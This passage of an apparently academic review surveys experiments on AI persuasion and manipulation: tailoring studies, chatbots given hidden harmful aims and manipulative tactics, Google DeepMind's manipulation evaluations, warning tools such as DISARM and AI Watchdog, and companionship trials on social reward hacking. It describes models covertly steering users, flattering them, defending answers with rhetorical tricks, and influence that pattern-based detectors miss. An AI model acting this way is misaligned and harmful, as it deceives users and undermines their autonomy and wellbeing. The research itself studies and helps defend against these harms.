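The best-known experiment on tailoring used live debates instead of single messages. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) recruited 900 people and asked for their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Each person then debated a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, arguing a randomly assigned side. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4, and in each case half of the opponents could see that person's survey answers. The researchers told GPT-4 to use this information to choose more convincing arguments. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate, which lasted about ten minutes.

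GPT-4 with personal data was the most persuasive debater. Its opponents had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with the other side after the debate than people who debated a human without such data. When GPT-4 with personal data and a human without it were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. Seeing the same survey answers did not detectably help human debaters.

The 81.2% combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 personal data. GPT-4 without the data already raised the odds by 21.9%, although that difference could have been chance. Multiplying the two effects gives the combined figure:

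$$1.219 \times 1.487 \approx 1.812$$

The estimate for tailoring alone is therefore an increase of nearly 49% in the odds. The original article reported this as statistically significant (P = 0.04), but in September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported in an *Author Correction* that they had made a calculation error and that the P value was 0.07. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 2.9% decrease in the odds to a 127.6% increase, so the data are consistent both with tailoring having no effect and with it more than doubling the odds.

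The comparison with human debaters still holds after the correction, but people have often cited the experiment as proof that personal data make AI more persuasive, and it can't support that. Each of the two conditions with GPT-4 had only 150 debates, too few to detect a modest effect. GPT-4's writing was also very similar in style with and without the data, by the researchers' measures. If tailoring did help, it probably worked through the choice of arguments, which measures of style could easily miss.

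### Tailoring compared with other ways to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran experiments large enough to detect small effects. Nearly 77,000 adults in the United Kingdom talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. They rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after. Averaged across versions of the AI, their ratings moved 9.4 points more than those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

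The researchers tailored the conversations in three ways. The simplest was to give the model the person's initial rating and their short written explanation of it. The second was to train the model on earlier conversations that included this information and nine facts about each person, such as age and political party. The third was to use a separate model, trained with the same information, to predict which of several possible replies would most persuade that person.

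Tailoring added 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The table compares this gain with the gains from other changes.

| Change | Points gained |
|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message written by it | 3.60 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
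| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, with openly available models | 2.32 |
| Telling the AI to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Training a model with ten times as much computing power (estimate) | 1.59 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, with companies' own finished models | 0.63 |
| Tailoring | 0.43 |

Tailoring had an effect, but it accounted for only about a twentieth of the average 9.4 points. A one-sentence instruction to use facts and evidence added five times as much as tailoring did, but it also made the AI less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

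*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants. It found an average difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans of only 0.02 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. It did not compare tailored with untailored messages, and only one of the seven studies, the GPT-4 debate experiment, used personal data. The search ended in May 2025 and several of the studies used GPT-3, so the average is weak evidence about current models.

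### Adapting to heart rate and pupil size

A profile usually stays the same throughout a conversation, but a system could respond to changes in a person's body. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) put virtual reality headsets with built-in sensors on 24 people. Each person had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they had chosen. In two of the conversations, the model received measurements of how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied while they listened and replied. Its instructions were to infer their state, adapt its tone and not mention the signals. Participants learned about this halfway through.

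Before participants knew about the signals, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 with the signals and 2.33 without them. Across all four conversations, participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with signals and 12 of 46 without. The average difference in movement was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale (confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). After the researchers told participants about the signals, the difference in persuasiveness ratings fell to 0.33 points and could have been chance. One participant said that even knowing about the signals, they "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

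These effects look large beside 0.43 points out of 100, but the experiment was tiny and had a serious weakness. When the researchers withheld the signals, they also removed the instructions to infer the person's state and adapt to it, and those instructions alone might have made the chatbot more persuasive. Its replies also contained fewer questions and more assertions when it had the signals, which perhaps anyone would have found more convincing.

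In an earlier check, human judges noticed emotional adaptation in 99.6% of cases when the model had both signals and instructions, but in only 15.1% when it had the instructions alone. The signals clearly changed what the model wrote, but the check doesn't show whether they had to be the participant's own. Wei and colleagues say that their results don't show that the chatbot recognised anyone's emotions. A simple test would be to give it the same instructions with another participant's heart rate. If people found it just as persuasive, the effect would not have depended on the chatbot knowing anything about them.

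### Why the results disagree

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the findings on personalisation as conflicting, but much of the conflict arises because the experiments made different comparisons. The 81.2% in the GPT-4 debates is a change in odds relative to a human opponent, whereas the 0.43 points is a change in average agreement relative to an AI without personal data. Only the corrected comparison between the two versions of GPT-4 measures the same effect as the larger study, and its confidence interval is too wide to contradict that study's result.

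The length of the exchange probably also affects how much personal data helps. An untailored single message is the same for everybody, whereas a chatbot that starts a conversation with no information can still respond to what the person writes. After nine minutes of discussion about immigration, it may have learned more about why someone objects to a policy than it could have worked out from their age and party. Personal data supplied in advance should therefore add less in longer conversations. GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage of the debates, so it had less chance to learn about its opponent, and a profile might have been more useful there.

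If this is right, experiments that give the AI a profile at the start are a poor model of the newcomer's assistant, whose profile of her is five months of conversations. To measure how much the assistant gains from those conversations, researchers would have to compare it with an assistant that had no memory of them. Withholding only a survey would not be enough.

Studies also differ in whether they measure how persuasive people find a message or how much their opinions change. People can find a message persuasive without changing their minds. One participant in Wei and colleagues' study said the chatbot had made valid points but had not changed their very strong opinion. An experiment that asks people to rate a message may therefore find a much larger benefit from tailoring than one that measures their opinions.

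The effect of personal data on persuasion also depends on how well a system uses it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, notes that a system with personal data has more options than one without. It suggests that researchers should stop asking whether personalisation can help and ask which kind helps most, and by how much. An ideal persuader could ignore useless information, so extra data would never make it less persuasive, but real models don't always manage this. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), a personalised AI debater did worse than a simple one, although a version that combined personal information with statistics did better than either.

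### The case that a strong general message is enough

Sceptics about tailoring can now cite evidence that AI is persuasive without it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models with several groups of human persuaders on ten political issues, with cash prizes for the best performers. The AI had instructions to persuade by providing information. It moved opinions 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 5.6 more than the best performers in a persuasion tournament, 5.9 more than professional canvassers, and 4.6 more than elite debaters, who included four world champions.

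In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to AI gave 21.3 pence more on average than a comparison group who had discussed something else, while those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from the number of checkable claims it made, about 37 per conversation. When the researchers restricted it to the speed and message length of a human debater, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how persuasive each kind of persuader was than the number of accurate claims. Participants could barely tell when they were being given false information.

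Some of the human persuaders relied more on stories, on the other person's values, or on asking questions and listening. These methods are closer to tailoring than listing facts is, but they were no more persuasive than relying on information. On this evidence, a company that wanted to change political opinions would do better to spend its money on a chatbot that produces many relevant claims than on learning about each voter.

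Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers found no lasting effect on donations. The conversations were one-off, and nobody tested whether an assistant that returned to the subject every evening could sustain the effect.

### Would knowledge of needs add more?

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz objected that the ten personal facts used in the earlier study were "simple sociodemographics", while their own research used "rich psychological characteristics". They also thought the model had barely tailored its messages. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) accepted the second point and agreed that other methods might work better. But they defended their choice of data, pointing out that decades of research have linked characteristics such as party and race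 to political opinions, and that campaigns can obtain this information.

That is a good defence of a study of political campaigns, but it doesn't help much with Human and Watkins's claim, because neither demographic facts nor personality scores show what somebody lacks. The newcomer might have a neighbour of the same sex, age, ethnicity, education, job and politics who has a full house and longs for an hour alone. In the debate experiment, GPT-4 would have received the same information about both. A personality test might not distinguish them either, since both could be shy.

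In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the AI people's own explanations of their opinions, which are much richer than a list of demographic facts, and the gain in persuasion was still small. Sceptics can reasonably reply that if knowing more about people greatly strengthened persuasion, the gain might have been larger. But a person's reasons for supporting a tax are not their needs, and the experiments don't show whether the AI would have gained more from knowing that somebody couldn't pay the rent.

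The finding about information may even support Human and Watkins. Facts about immigration or taxes are public, so an AI can produce dozens of them for anybody. Facts that bear on whether the newcomer needs company or quiet are nearly all about her, such as how she felt after choir practice, why she refused the invitations, and how she sleeps after an evening alone. An assistant that knows nothing about her has very few such facts to use, while one with a five-month record could fill its reply with accurate and relevant details. If people are persuaded by the number of relevant claims, then knowledge of a person should matter much more when the subject is that person than when it is politics. Nobody appears to have tested this, and studies of political opinions are poorly suited to doing so.

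Simulations suggest that detailed personal information could help AI persuade people. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models as persuaders in debates, counselling and everyday requests. Another model played the people they were trying to persuade, each with a detailed profile. When the persuaders could read these profiles, their persuasion scores in the debates rose by an average of 18.24%. Inaccurate profiles made little difference, so the benefit seems to have come from correct information.

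But the persuader was reading the same description that the other model used to decide how to respond, which it would not have for a real person. The model that played the people also did the scoring. Han and colleagues compared the simulated people with human participants and found moderate agreement, but the comparison involved only five people. The result is best read as an upper estimate of what a perfect profile might add, not as a prediction about real users.

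These experiments also didn't test another use of personal knowledge, choosing whom to influence and when. In most of them, the researchers assigned people to conversations at random and reported an average. This is the right way to measure what tailoring adds to a message, but it can hide a large effect on a few people. If tailoring added 20 points for 2% of participants and nothing for everyone else, the average gain would be 0.4 points, almost exactly what the largest study found. There is no evidence that the gain was distributed this way, but if it was, a company with a record of its users' needs could focus its efforts on the 2%.

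## Experiments with AI advisers that have hidden or harmful aims

People who ask a chatbot for advice usually expect help, so they are less likely to look for an opposing aim than they would be in a debate. Since 2025, several research groups have studied what happens when that expectation is wrong by giving a chatbot a hidden goal, letting people ask it for advice, and measuring what changed. These experiments are closer to what philosophers call manipulation than most experiments on tailored messages are.

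### Advice on purchases and emotional problems

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 233 people each discussed three imaginary situations with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some participants considered purchases: a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop. Others considered emotional problems: low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work. Each situation came with a pre-written request for advice and four options, one good and three harmful.

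The harmful purchases were a product that probably didn't exist, one that had more than the buyer needed and was over budget, and one that was cheap at first but required a costly subscription. The harmful responses to emotional problems were avoiding the problem, venting without trying to solve it, and blaming oneself. The good response was to take practical steps and turn to supportive people.

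Participants rated the options out of 10, talked to one of three versions of the chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The first version had instructions to give unbiased help. The second secretly promoted a particular harmful option, and its instructions awarded it 100 points for succeeding, 50 for steering the person to a different harmful option, and none for the good one. The third had the same aim and also a list of established manipulation tactics, such as charm and guilt trips. The table shows how often participants' highest-rated option changed.

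| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for purchases, 35.8% for the neutral version and 62.3% for the one with a hidden aim, which would reduce the gap from 33 points to about 27. The reported effect size fits the figures in the table. The gap is large either way, but the harmful changes include switches from one harmful option to another, so 61.4% isn't the share of people who gave up a good choice. The ratings are easier to interpret. Compared with the neutral group, participants who talked to a manipulative version ended up rating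 the promoted option 0.34 to 0.68 standard deviations higher and the good option 0.54 to 0.84 lower.

Sabour and colleagues' experiment gives little reason to think that manipulation worked better for purchases than for emotional problems, although they conclude that people are more susceptible to it over purchases. They base this on participants changing to a harmful option in 49.4% of cases involving purchases and 32.2% of those involving emotional problems. But these figures combine all three versions of the chatbot, and participants who used the neutral version also changed to a harmful option more often for purchases. The version with a hidden aim raised the rate above the neutral version's by a similar amount in both areas, 33 and 30 percentage points.

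The list of tactics made no clear difference to people's choices. Sabour and colleagues infer that a hidden aim alone is enough to influence those choices, but the version without the list also had instructions to consider the participant's beliefs, emotions and weaknesses. GPT-4o had presumably also learned many such tactics from its training data. The result still suggests that a company could build a manipulative adviser without an expert in psychology.

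Most participants found the manipulative versions helpful. For purchases, 13.2% of those who talked to the version without the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 28.9% for the version with the list. Yet harmful changes were almost as common with the version with the list as with the one without it. For emotional problems, fewer than 10% mentioned such signs with either version. The researchers did not ask about ulterior motives directly, so other participants may have had suspicions they didn't mention.

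Participants changed a hypothetical choice, since nobody had to pay for the subscription. The pre-written request had already specified what the imaginary person needed. Participants who came to prefer the overpriced tracker might have decided that the person needed its extra features, or might just have liked it more, and the ratings don't distinguish between the two. All three versions of the chatbot also had the participant's personality scores, so the trial can't show whether knowing them made manipulation easier.

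### Everyday advice with a harmful or prosocial aim

In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people in the United States and United Kingdom each chose a question they might realistically ask, such as "I feel lonely and like I have no one to talk to." They rated a related statement from 0 to 100, exchanged five to ten messages with GPT-4o, and rated the statement again. For the question about loneliness, the statement was "AI can provide emotional or mental health support".

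The researchers randomly assigned participants to six conditions. GPT-4o had either a harmful hidden aim, such as making the user dependent on the chatbot, a prosocial hidden aim, such as supporting the user's well-being, or no hidden aim. In each case, it either had a profile of the participant or did not. When it had a hidden aim, it also had instructions to use manipulative tactics. The profiles came from a questionnaire about topics such as demographics, values and personality.

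Shen and colleagues' example of the harmful aim closely resembles the replies the newcomer might get. The chatbot tells a lonely user "I can be the one place you come to", and mentions that she is introverted. The prosocial conditions are useful because they separate the method from its purpose. On the hidden-influence account, a chatbot that secretly steered her towards her friends would still be manipulating her, even though she might be better off.

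Much of the analysis concerns whether software can detect when such influence is working. The researchers applied four existing methods of detecting manipulation or persuasion to the conversations, but the scores did not correlate with how far people's beliefs moved. Language models that predicted the movement directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5. Correlations of that size account for only 9% to 25% of the variation between people, and some models consistently predicted too much or too little change.

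The comparison with the detection methods counted the size of each change but not its direction, so someone who moved ten points away from the chatbot's aim counted the same as someone who moved ten points towards it. The result therefore shows that manipulative language is a poor sign of how much a conversation affects somebody, but not whether such language pushes people in the intended direction.

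Some of the beliefs that changed in this study were about ways of meeting a need, but the statements participants rated were general. A lonely woman could agree more strongly that AI can provide emotional support, which is partly true, and still know that she needs friends. Asking her to rate "Talking to an AI would give me the company I need" would have measured something much closer to Human and Watkins's concern.

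The comparison between chatbots with and without a profile also doesn't isolate the effect of knowing a person's needs. A participant who wrote in her first message that she was lonely revealed that need to the chatbot whether or not it had her profile. The profile could add only facts about the kind of person she was.

### Google DeepMind's experiments in three countries

The largest of these projects tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a paper from Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, describes nine experiments on public policy, finance and health. Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and gave their opinion again.

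A third of the participants learned by turning over cards with one-sided arguments. The others talked to Gemini for at least five exchanges. Gemini always had a covert goal. One version of its instructions told it to use specific manipulative tactics. The other version did not mention such tactics and told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.

The researchers also let participants act on their opinions. In the policy task, people could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about £3. In the finance task, they divided an imaginary £1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a seemingly real £1 bonus on their strategy. In the health task, they compared two food supplements, one stronger and one with less risk of side effects, and could give up part of their bonus for a trial pack. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious,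 as participants learned afterwards.

| Subject | Outcomes more common with Gemini than with cards | Effect of telling Gemini to use manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Stronger opinions, reversed opinions and signing the petition | No clear difference |
| Finance | Stronger opinions, reversed opinions and staking the bonus | More people strengthened their opinions |
| Health | Reversed opinions, but only with manipulative tactics | More people reversed their opinions |

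Gemini did not clearly increase donations in the policy task or purchases of the trial pack in the health task. On health, Gemini without instructions to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's opinions. The researchers suggest that Gemini's safety training may have made it cautious and repetitive on medical subjects. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews by ordinary users.

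The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so part of Gemini's advantage over the cards may come from conversation itself. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with a language model changes opinions more than a message written by the same model. Comparing the two versions of Gemini is a better test of what the manipulative tactics added, and that comparison showed few differences.

Results differed between countries on every outcome, and the Indian sample differed most. On policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to take actions such as signing a petition or spending a bonus, but less likely to strengthen their opinions. The country comparisons combined the experimental groups, so they may partly reflect how readily people in each country do these things, whoever asks. Even so, they show that a change of opinion does not reliably predict what people will do.

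These participants changed their beliefs and, in some tasks, choices that seemed to involve real money. The experiments did not measure whether participants changed their view of what they needed. In the health task, for example, people chose sleep, digestion or inflammation as their concern before talking with Gemini. Gemini then tried to influence which supplement they preferred, not which concern they thought they had.

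### Why more manipulative tactics did not mean more success

DeepMind's researchers distinguish propensity (how often a model uses manipulative tactics) from efficacy (how often people change their beliefs or behaviour). They used another language model to check Gemini's replies about public policy for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, pressure to conform, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception.

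Gemini used at least one of the tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to, and in 8.8% when it was not. But the two versions did not clearly differ in their effect on participants' opinions about policy or their willingness to sign or donate.

One likely reason is that much of the persuasion came from ordinary arguments. Even when Gemini was instructed to manipulate, about 70% of its replies contained none of the eight tactics. The experiments on political persuasion found that a chatbot can be very persuasive by providing a lot of relevant information.

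The tactics also seemed to differ in their effects. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned other people or made participants doubt their surroundings. A total count doesn't distinguish between these tactics. If one chatbot tries to make users feel guilty in 30 of 100 replies and another maligns its critics in 9 of 100, the first has a propensity more than three times as high, but the second might change more minds.

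These correlations don't prove that fear and guilt backfire. Gemini may have used these tactics because a participant was already resisting. The count also leaves out influence outside the eight tactics, such as presenting only the true facts that favour one side.

A model's propensity to manipulate still matters. DeepMind's researchers regard trying to bypass someone's judgement as harmful in itself, even if the attempt fails. Developers can also count manipulative tactics before releasing a model, whereas measuring their success requires human participants. But a count from one setting may be a poor predictor of the count in another. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding tested six models in six settings, from negotiations to tasks that the models carried out on their own. They ranked the models in each setting by how often each one manipulated, and the rankings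 had an average correlation of only 0.055 between settings.

### The threshold in Google DeepMind's safety framework

DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how the company tracks capabilities that could lead to severe harm, now includes an exploratory "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation (King, 2026, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*). This level covers models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour through direct conversations, in ways that could lead to such harm.

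Because the threshold concerns a capability, evidence about whether manipulation works is more directly relevant to it than a count of manipulative tactics. But the researchers could not ethically cause severe harm, so they measured effects far smaller than the harm the threshold covers, such as a changed preference between invented supplements. King says DeepMind is exploring ethical ways to study more serious situations, including conversations about deeply held personal beliefs.

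The threshold also fits deliberate misuse better than it fits the newcomer's assistant. If a company tuned an assistant to get people to use it more, and it gradually persuaded lonely people to stay at home, there might be no misuse in the ordinary sense. Whether the result counted as severe harm would depend on how many users it affected and how badly.

### Which forms of influence the experiments resemble

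Most of the tasks resemble a swap of satisfiers. They started from a given goal, such as better sleep or a good return on savings, and measured whether the chatbot could change how people pursued it. They provide much less evidence about the other three forms.

| Form of influence | Closest task | What a direct test would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional offer | None. The subscription product had unfavourable terms, but the chatbot did not withhold help until people agreed to something | Whether people accept worse terms when the chatbot knows that their need is urgent |
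| Redefinition | Steering a buyer towards features beyond the stated requirements | Whether people change their account of what they need |
| False satisfaction | Persuading a lonely person that AI can provide emotional support | Whether people come to believe that they already have enough company |
| Swap of satisfiers | Choosing between trackers, funds, supplements or ways of coping | Whether the new choice meets the need less well than the old one |

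Sabour and colleagues came closest to fully testing a swap, because they decided in advance which options were harmful. In DeepMind's finance and health tasks, either option could suit some people. A cautious saver and a young investor might sensibly choose different funds, for example, so a change of preference in these tasks shows influence but not necessarily harm.

Testing redefinition would require participants with problems of their own, because fixed scenarios specify what participants need. Researchers could ask people who had recently moved to a new city what they most needed, let them talk to a chatbot, and then ask again.

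### Tests of warnings and detection tools

Smith and colleagues' DISARM interface, which reduced belief change by 78%, labels manipulative replies. Users can open a label to see which words the interface flagged as manipulative, how the tactic works and which hidden incentive it may serve. After interviewing 12 people, the researchers removed a panel that kept a running list of every tactic, because users found it overwhelming and rarely opened it. They also made the chatbot subtler for the main experiment, because several interviewees had recognised the first version's aims without help.

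People who used DISARM both noticed the manipulation and resisted it, at least by their own ratings. They rated the advice as more biased and the chatbot as less ethical and reliable, and their beliefs changed less. However, the interface had disclosed that the chatbot was manipulative and what its aim was, so some may have kept their ratings steady to avoid looking gullible. A choice in which they had something to lose would be stronger evidence of resistance.

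*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did as well as what they noticed. Its tool, an animated dog, monitors a conversation for five patterns, including flattery, brand favouritism, and claims to have human feelings or experiences. In the experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that followed a script containing these patterns.

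Some participants had no tool. Others either learned about the patterns beforehand or received warnings when the patterns occurred, and some in each of these groups also had to write a response to a prompt. Participants without the tool followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Warnings reduced this to 53.7% when participants did not have to write a response. When they did, the rate was 63.0%, which was not clearly different from either of the other two rates. Learning about the patterns in advance did not significantly reduce compliance.

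The successful warnings did not make people noticeably better at reporting manipulation. Across the experiment, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative reply, and the awareness they reported afterwards did not differ significantly between groups. They may have noticed more than they flagged, since flagging took effort and gained them nothing. Some people evidently resisted more without reporting greater awareness, but more than half of the recommendations still succeeded.

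Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which people recognised that an assistant was steering their purchases but often chose the promoted product anyway. In another shopping task, fewer than one in four participants noticed the steering, and labelling products as sponsored did not significantly reduce its effect. Telling users about an influence therefore does not necessarily help them resist it.

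The AI Watchdog experiment had about 30 people in each group, so researchers should repeat it and, ideally, record how often warnings lead people to reject good advice.

Both tools look mainly for recognisable tactics or patterns, so they may not help much when an adviser redefines what a person needs. "What you need is quiet" contains no flattery, urgency or brand name, and later advice that builds on it can be entirely true. The findings on detection also suggest that a tool that responds to manipulative language could give most of its warnings in conversations that change people very little.

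### What these experiments can show about ordinary use

In most of these experiments, researchers told the model to pursue a hidden aim, so the results show what a model can do under such instructions, not how often ordinary products behave this way. The setup has a real-world parallel, since a company can also give its chatbot hidden instructions. Simulations by Williams and colleagues also showed that training on approval can lead a model to manipulate without being instructed to.

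*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. When they challenged an AI system's analysis, it tended to defend its answer with more arguments and emotional appeals instead of reconsidering. This could mislead people badly, but the study doesn't show that the system had a hidden aim, and the consultants were evaluating analyses rather than their own needs.

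Paying participants could bias the results in either direction. Someone who loses nothing by choosing a bad fitness tracker may change their mind more easily than a real buyer would. But people who know they are in an experiment may be more alert than someone writing to a familiar assistant late at night. Sabour and colleagues also excluded people with physical or mental illnesses, which was ethically right but removed some of the people a manipulative adviser might affect most.

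The conversations were also short, and researchers took the main measurements immediately afterwards. The experiments therefore cannot show whether five months of conversations would make the newcomer trust her assistant more or give her time to notice that it was manipulating her. They also don't show whether a changed belief would last after an invitation from a friend.

Short conversations could still test whether redefinition changes how people judge later advice, which is its most distinctive effect. Researchers could have a chatbot suggest to some lonely volunteers that they need quiet, and to others that they need company. A week later, a different adviser would give everyone the same accurate information about going to a dinner or spending the evening at home. If the two groups chose differently, the first conversation would have influenced a decision that the first chatbot never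 mentioned. Because the experiment could persuade some lonely people to stay at home, researchers would need to limit it carefully and explain it fully to the volunteers afterwards.

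## Trials of AI companionship lasting weeks

Several research groups have studied people who talk to an AI every day for a week or more, usually focusing on the need for company. This need suits such trials because researchers can separately measure how much people want to keep talking to the AI, how much they enjoy it, and whether they become less lonely. With hunger, the equivalent measures nearly always go together, since people who want bread generally enjoy it and are less hungry afterwards.

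When the measures diverge, the pattern suggests what has happened. If people feel less lonely and still see their friends as often, the AI has probably met part of the need. If they feel less lonely but eat alone more and lose touch with friends, they may wrongly believe they have enough company (false satisfaction) or have decided they need less of it (redefinition). If they want the AI more but enjoy it less and remain as lonely as before, the AI has created a want without meeting the need. Loneliness questionnaires measure how people feel, so researchers must also record something countable, such as meals with other people, to distinguish a met need from false satisfaction.

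### Social reward hacking

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, apply the three needs in Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's self-determination theory to long relationships with AI. They describe autonomy as making choices that are authentically one's own, competence as the experience of mastering something, and relatedness as the experience of belonging. An AI could give people a shallow version of each. An assistant that does someone's work may make them feel competent while their own skills decline, and a companion that never disagrees may make them feel connected while they lose practice at compromising with other people.

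Doyal and Gough would say that the newcomer could lack close relationships no matter how she felt. If relatedness is an experience, it is less clear what she still lacks on an evening when she feels that she belongs. But self-determination theory also predicts that people do better when their needs are met. If she feels connected every night for five months and her well-being doesn't improve, the feeling was a poor sign that the assistant had met her need.

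In AI safety, "reward hacking" means earning a high score in a way the system's developers did not want, as when a cleaning robot knocks over vases to have more mess to clean up. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues define social reward hacking as an AI's use of social cues to shape users' preferences and perceptions in ways that earn it short-term rewards at the expense of users' long-term well-being. The rewards might be longer conversations, more personal information or better ratings. Their examples include flattery and emotional tactics that discourage people from leaving. They worry most about social reward hacking that neither the company nor the user intends.

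Flattery works on many people, so social reward hacking requires little knowledge of a person's needs. The paper still predicts that personalisation will strengthen it, because an assistant that remembers someone is harder to replace.

### A trial that varied how much the AI sought a relationship

Some of the same researchers then ran the most detailed trial of this kind, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). They used Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta that represents text internally as long lists of numbers. They trained a "steering vector", a fixed list of numbers. Adding it to the model's internal numbers makes replies warmer and more personal, and subtracting it makes them colder. With the full vector added, the model joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and signalled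 that it cared about the relationship. Unlike a written instruction, the vector kept working when users asked the model to behave differently.

The trial enrolled 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom, who talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five strengths of the vector, from fully subtracted to fully added. They also randomized whether people discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. The table compares the two warmer versions with the two colder ones. All the scales run from 0 to 100, except the health measures.

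| Measure | Warmer versions compared with colder ones | Change in the gap over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | 7.4 points higher | Shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference | No clear change |
| How well it seemed to understand people | 10.3 points higher | Shrank |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 points higher | Grew |
| Intention to seek AI company in future | 5.8 points higher | Measured only before and after |
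| Emotional health | No clear difference | Measured only before and after |
| Social health (loneliness and contact with others) | No clear difference | Measured only before and after |

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something from wanting it, since a gambler may crave the next bet yet enjoy each one less. Kirk and colleagues conclude that liking and wanting diverged in a similar way here. Warmth made people sadder when the conversations ended and more eager for AI company in future, even as they found the warm AI less appealing over time. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so these differences cannot be due to lonely people choosing a warmer AI.

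But the changes over time were small. People rated the warmer versions 0.17 points less engaging each session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the colder versions rose slightly faster than that. Sadness at the end of the week increased by about 2 points a week across all versions, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Someone might be equally sad when an evening class ends, which we wouldn't normally call dependence.

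The researchers also classified each participant by whether liking and wanting had risen or fallen. About 23% wanted the AI more while liking it less. Warmth accounts for only part of this, since giving people a warmer version instead of a colder one added about one such person for every 23 people. The increase was one for every 11 when people who discussed personal matters with a warmer version were compared with people who discussed policy with a colder one. The classification used only the direction of each change, so a person with two tiny changes counted the same as someone who had become very attached.

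On average, a month with a warmer AI made very little difference to people's emotional or social health compared with a month with a colder one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in emotional health ran from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better, and for social health from 0.02 worse to 0.10 better. People who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. This doesn't show that these conversations harmed them, because discussing policy may have done people some good.

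It is hard to say which part of the warmth mattered. In separate tests, strengthening the vector also made the model much more likely to agree with whatever a user said, so people may have become attached to its agreement as much as to its friendliness.

The trial did not test social reward hacking directly, because the researchers set the warmth themselves instead of studying warmth that came from a company's training. But its results suggest how training might go wrong. A developer who relied on ratings of first conversations would see an 11-point advantage for warmth and overestimate how much people would value it later. A developer who waited a month would still see a 4-point advantage and might also choose the warmer model. Moderate warmth, with half the vector added, produced the most attachment and the highest ratings. By the researchers' measure, the typical model released in 2025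 already behaved as if a little over a quarter of the vector had been added.

### Did it matter that the AI remembered people?

The comparison between models with and without memory is one of the few randomised tests of how keeping a record of someone changes an AI's effect on them. The record contained summaries of the person's circumstances, preferences and emotions, and of the advice the AI had given. Participants noticed the difference, rating how far the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations at 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without. But memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the AI, or on their emotional and social health. It increased how much they saw the AI as a friend by 3 points, compared with 14 points for warmth.

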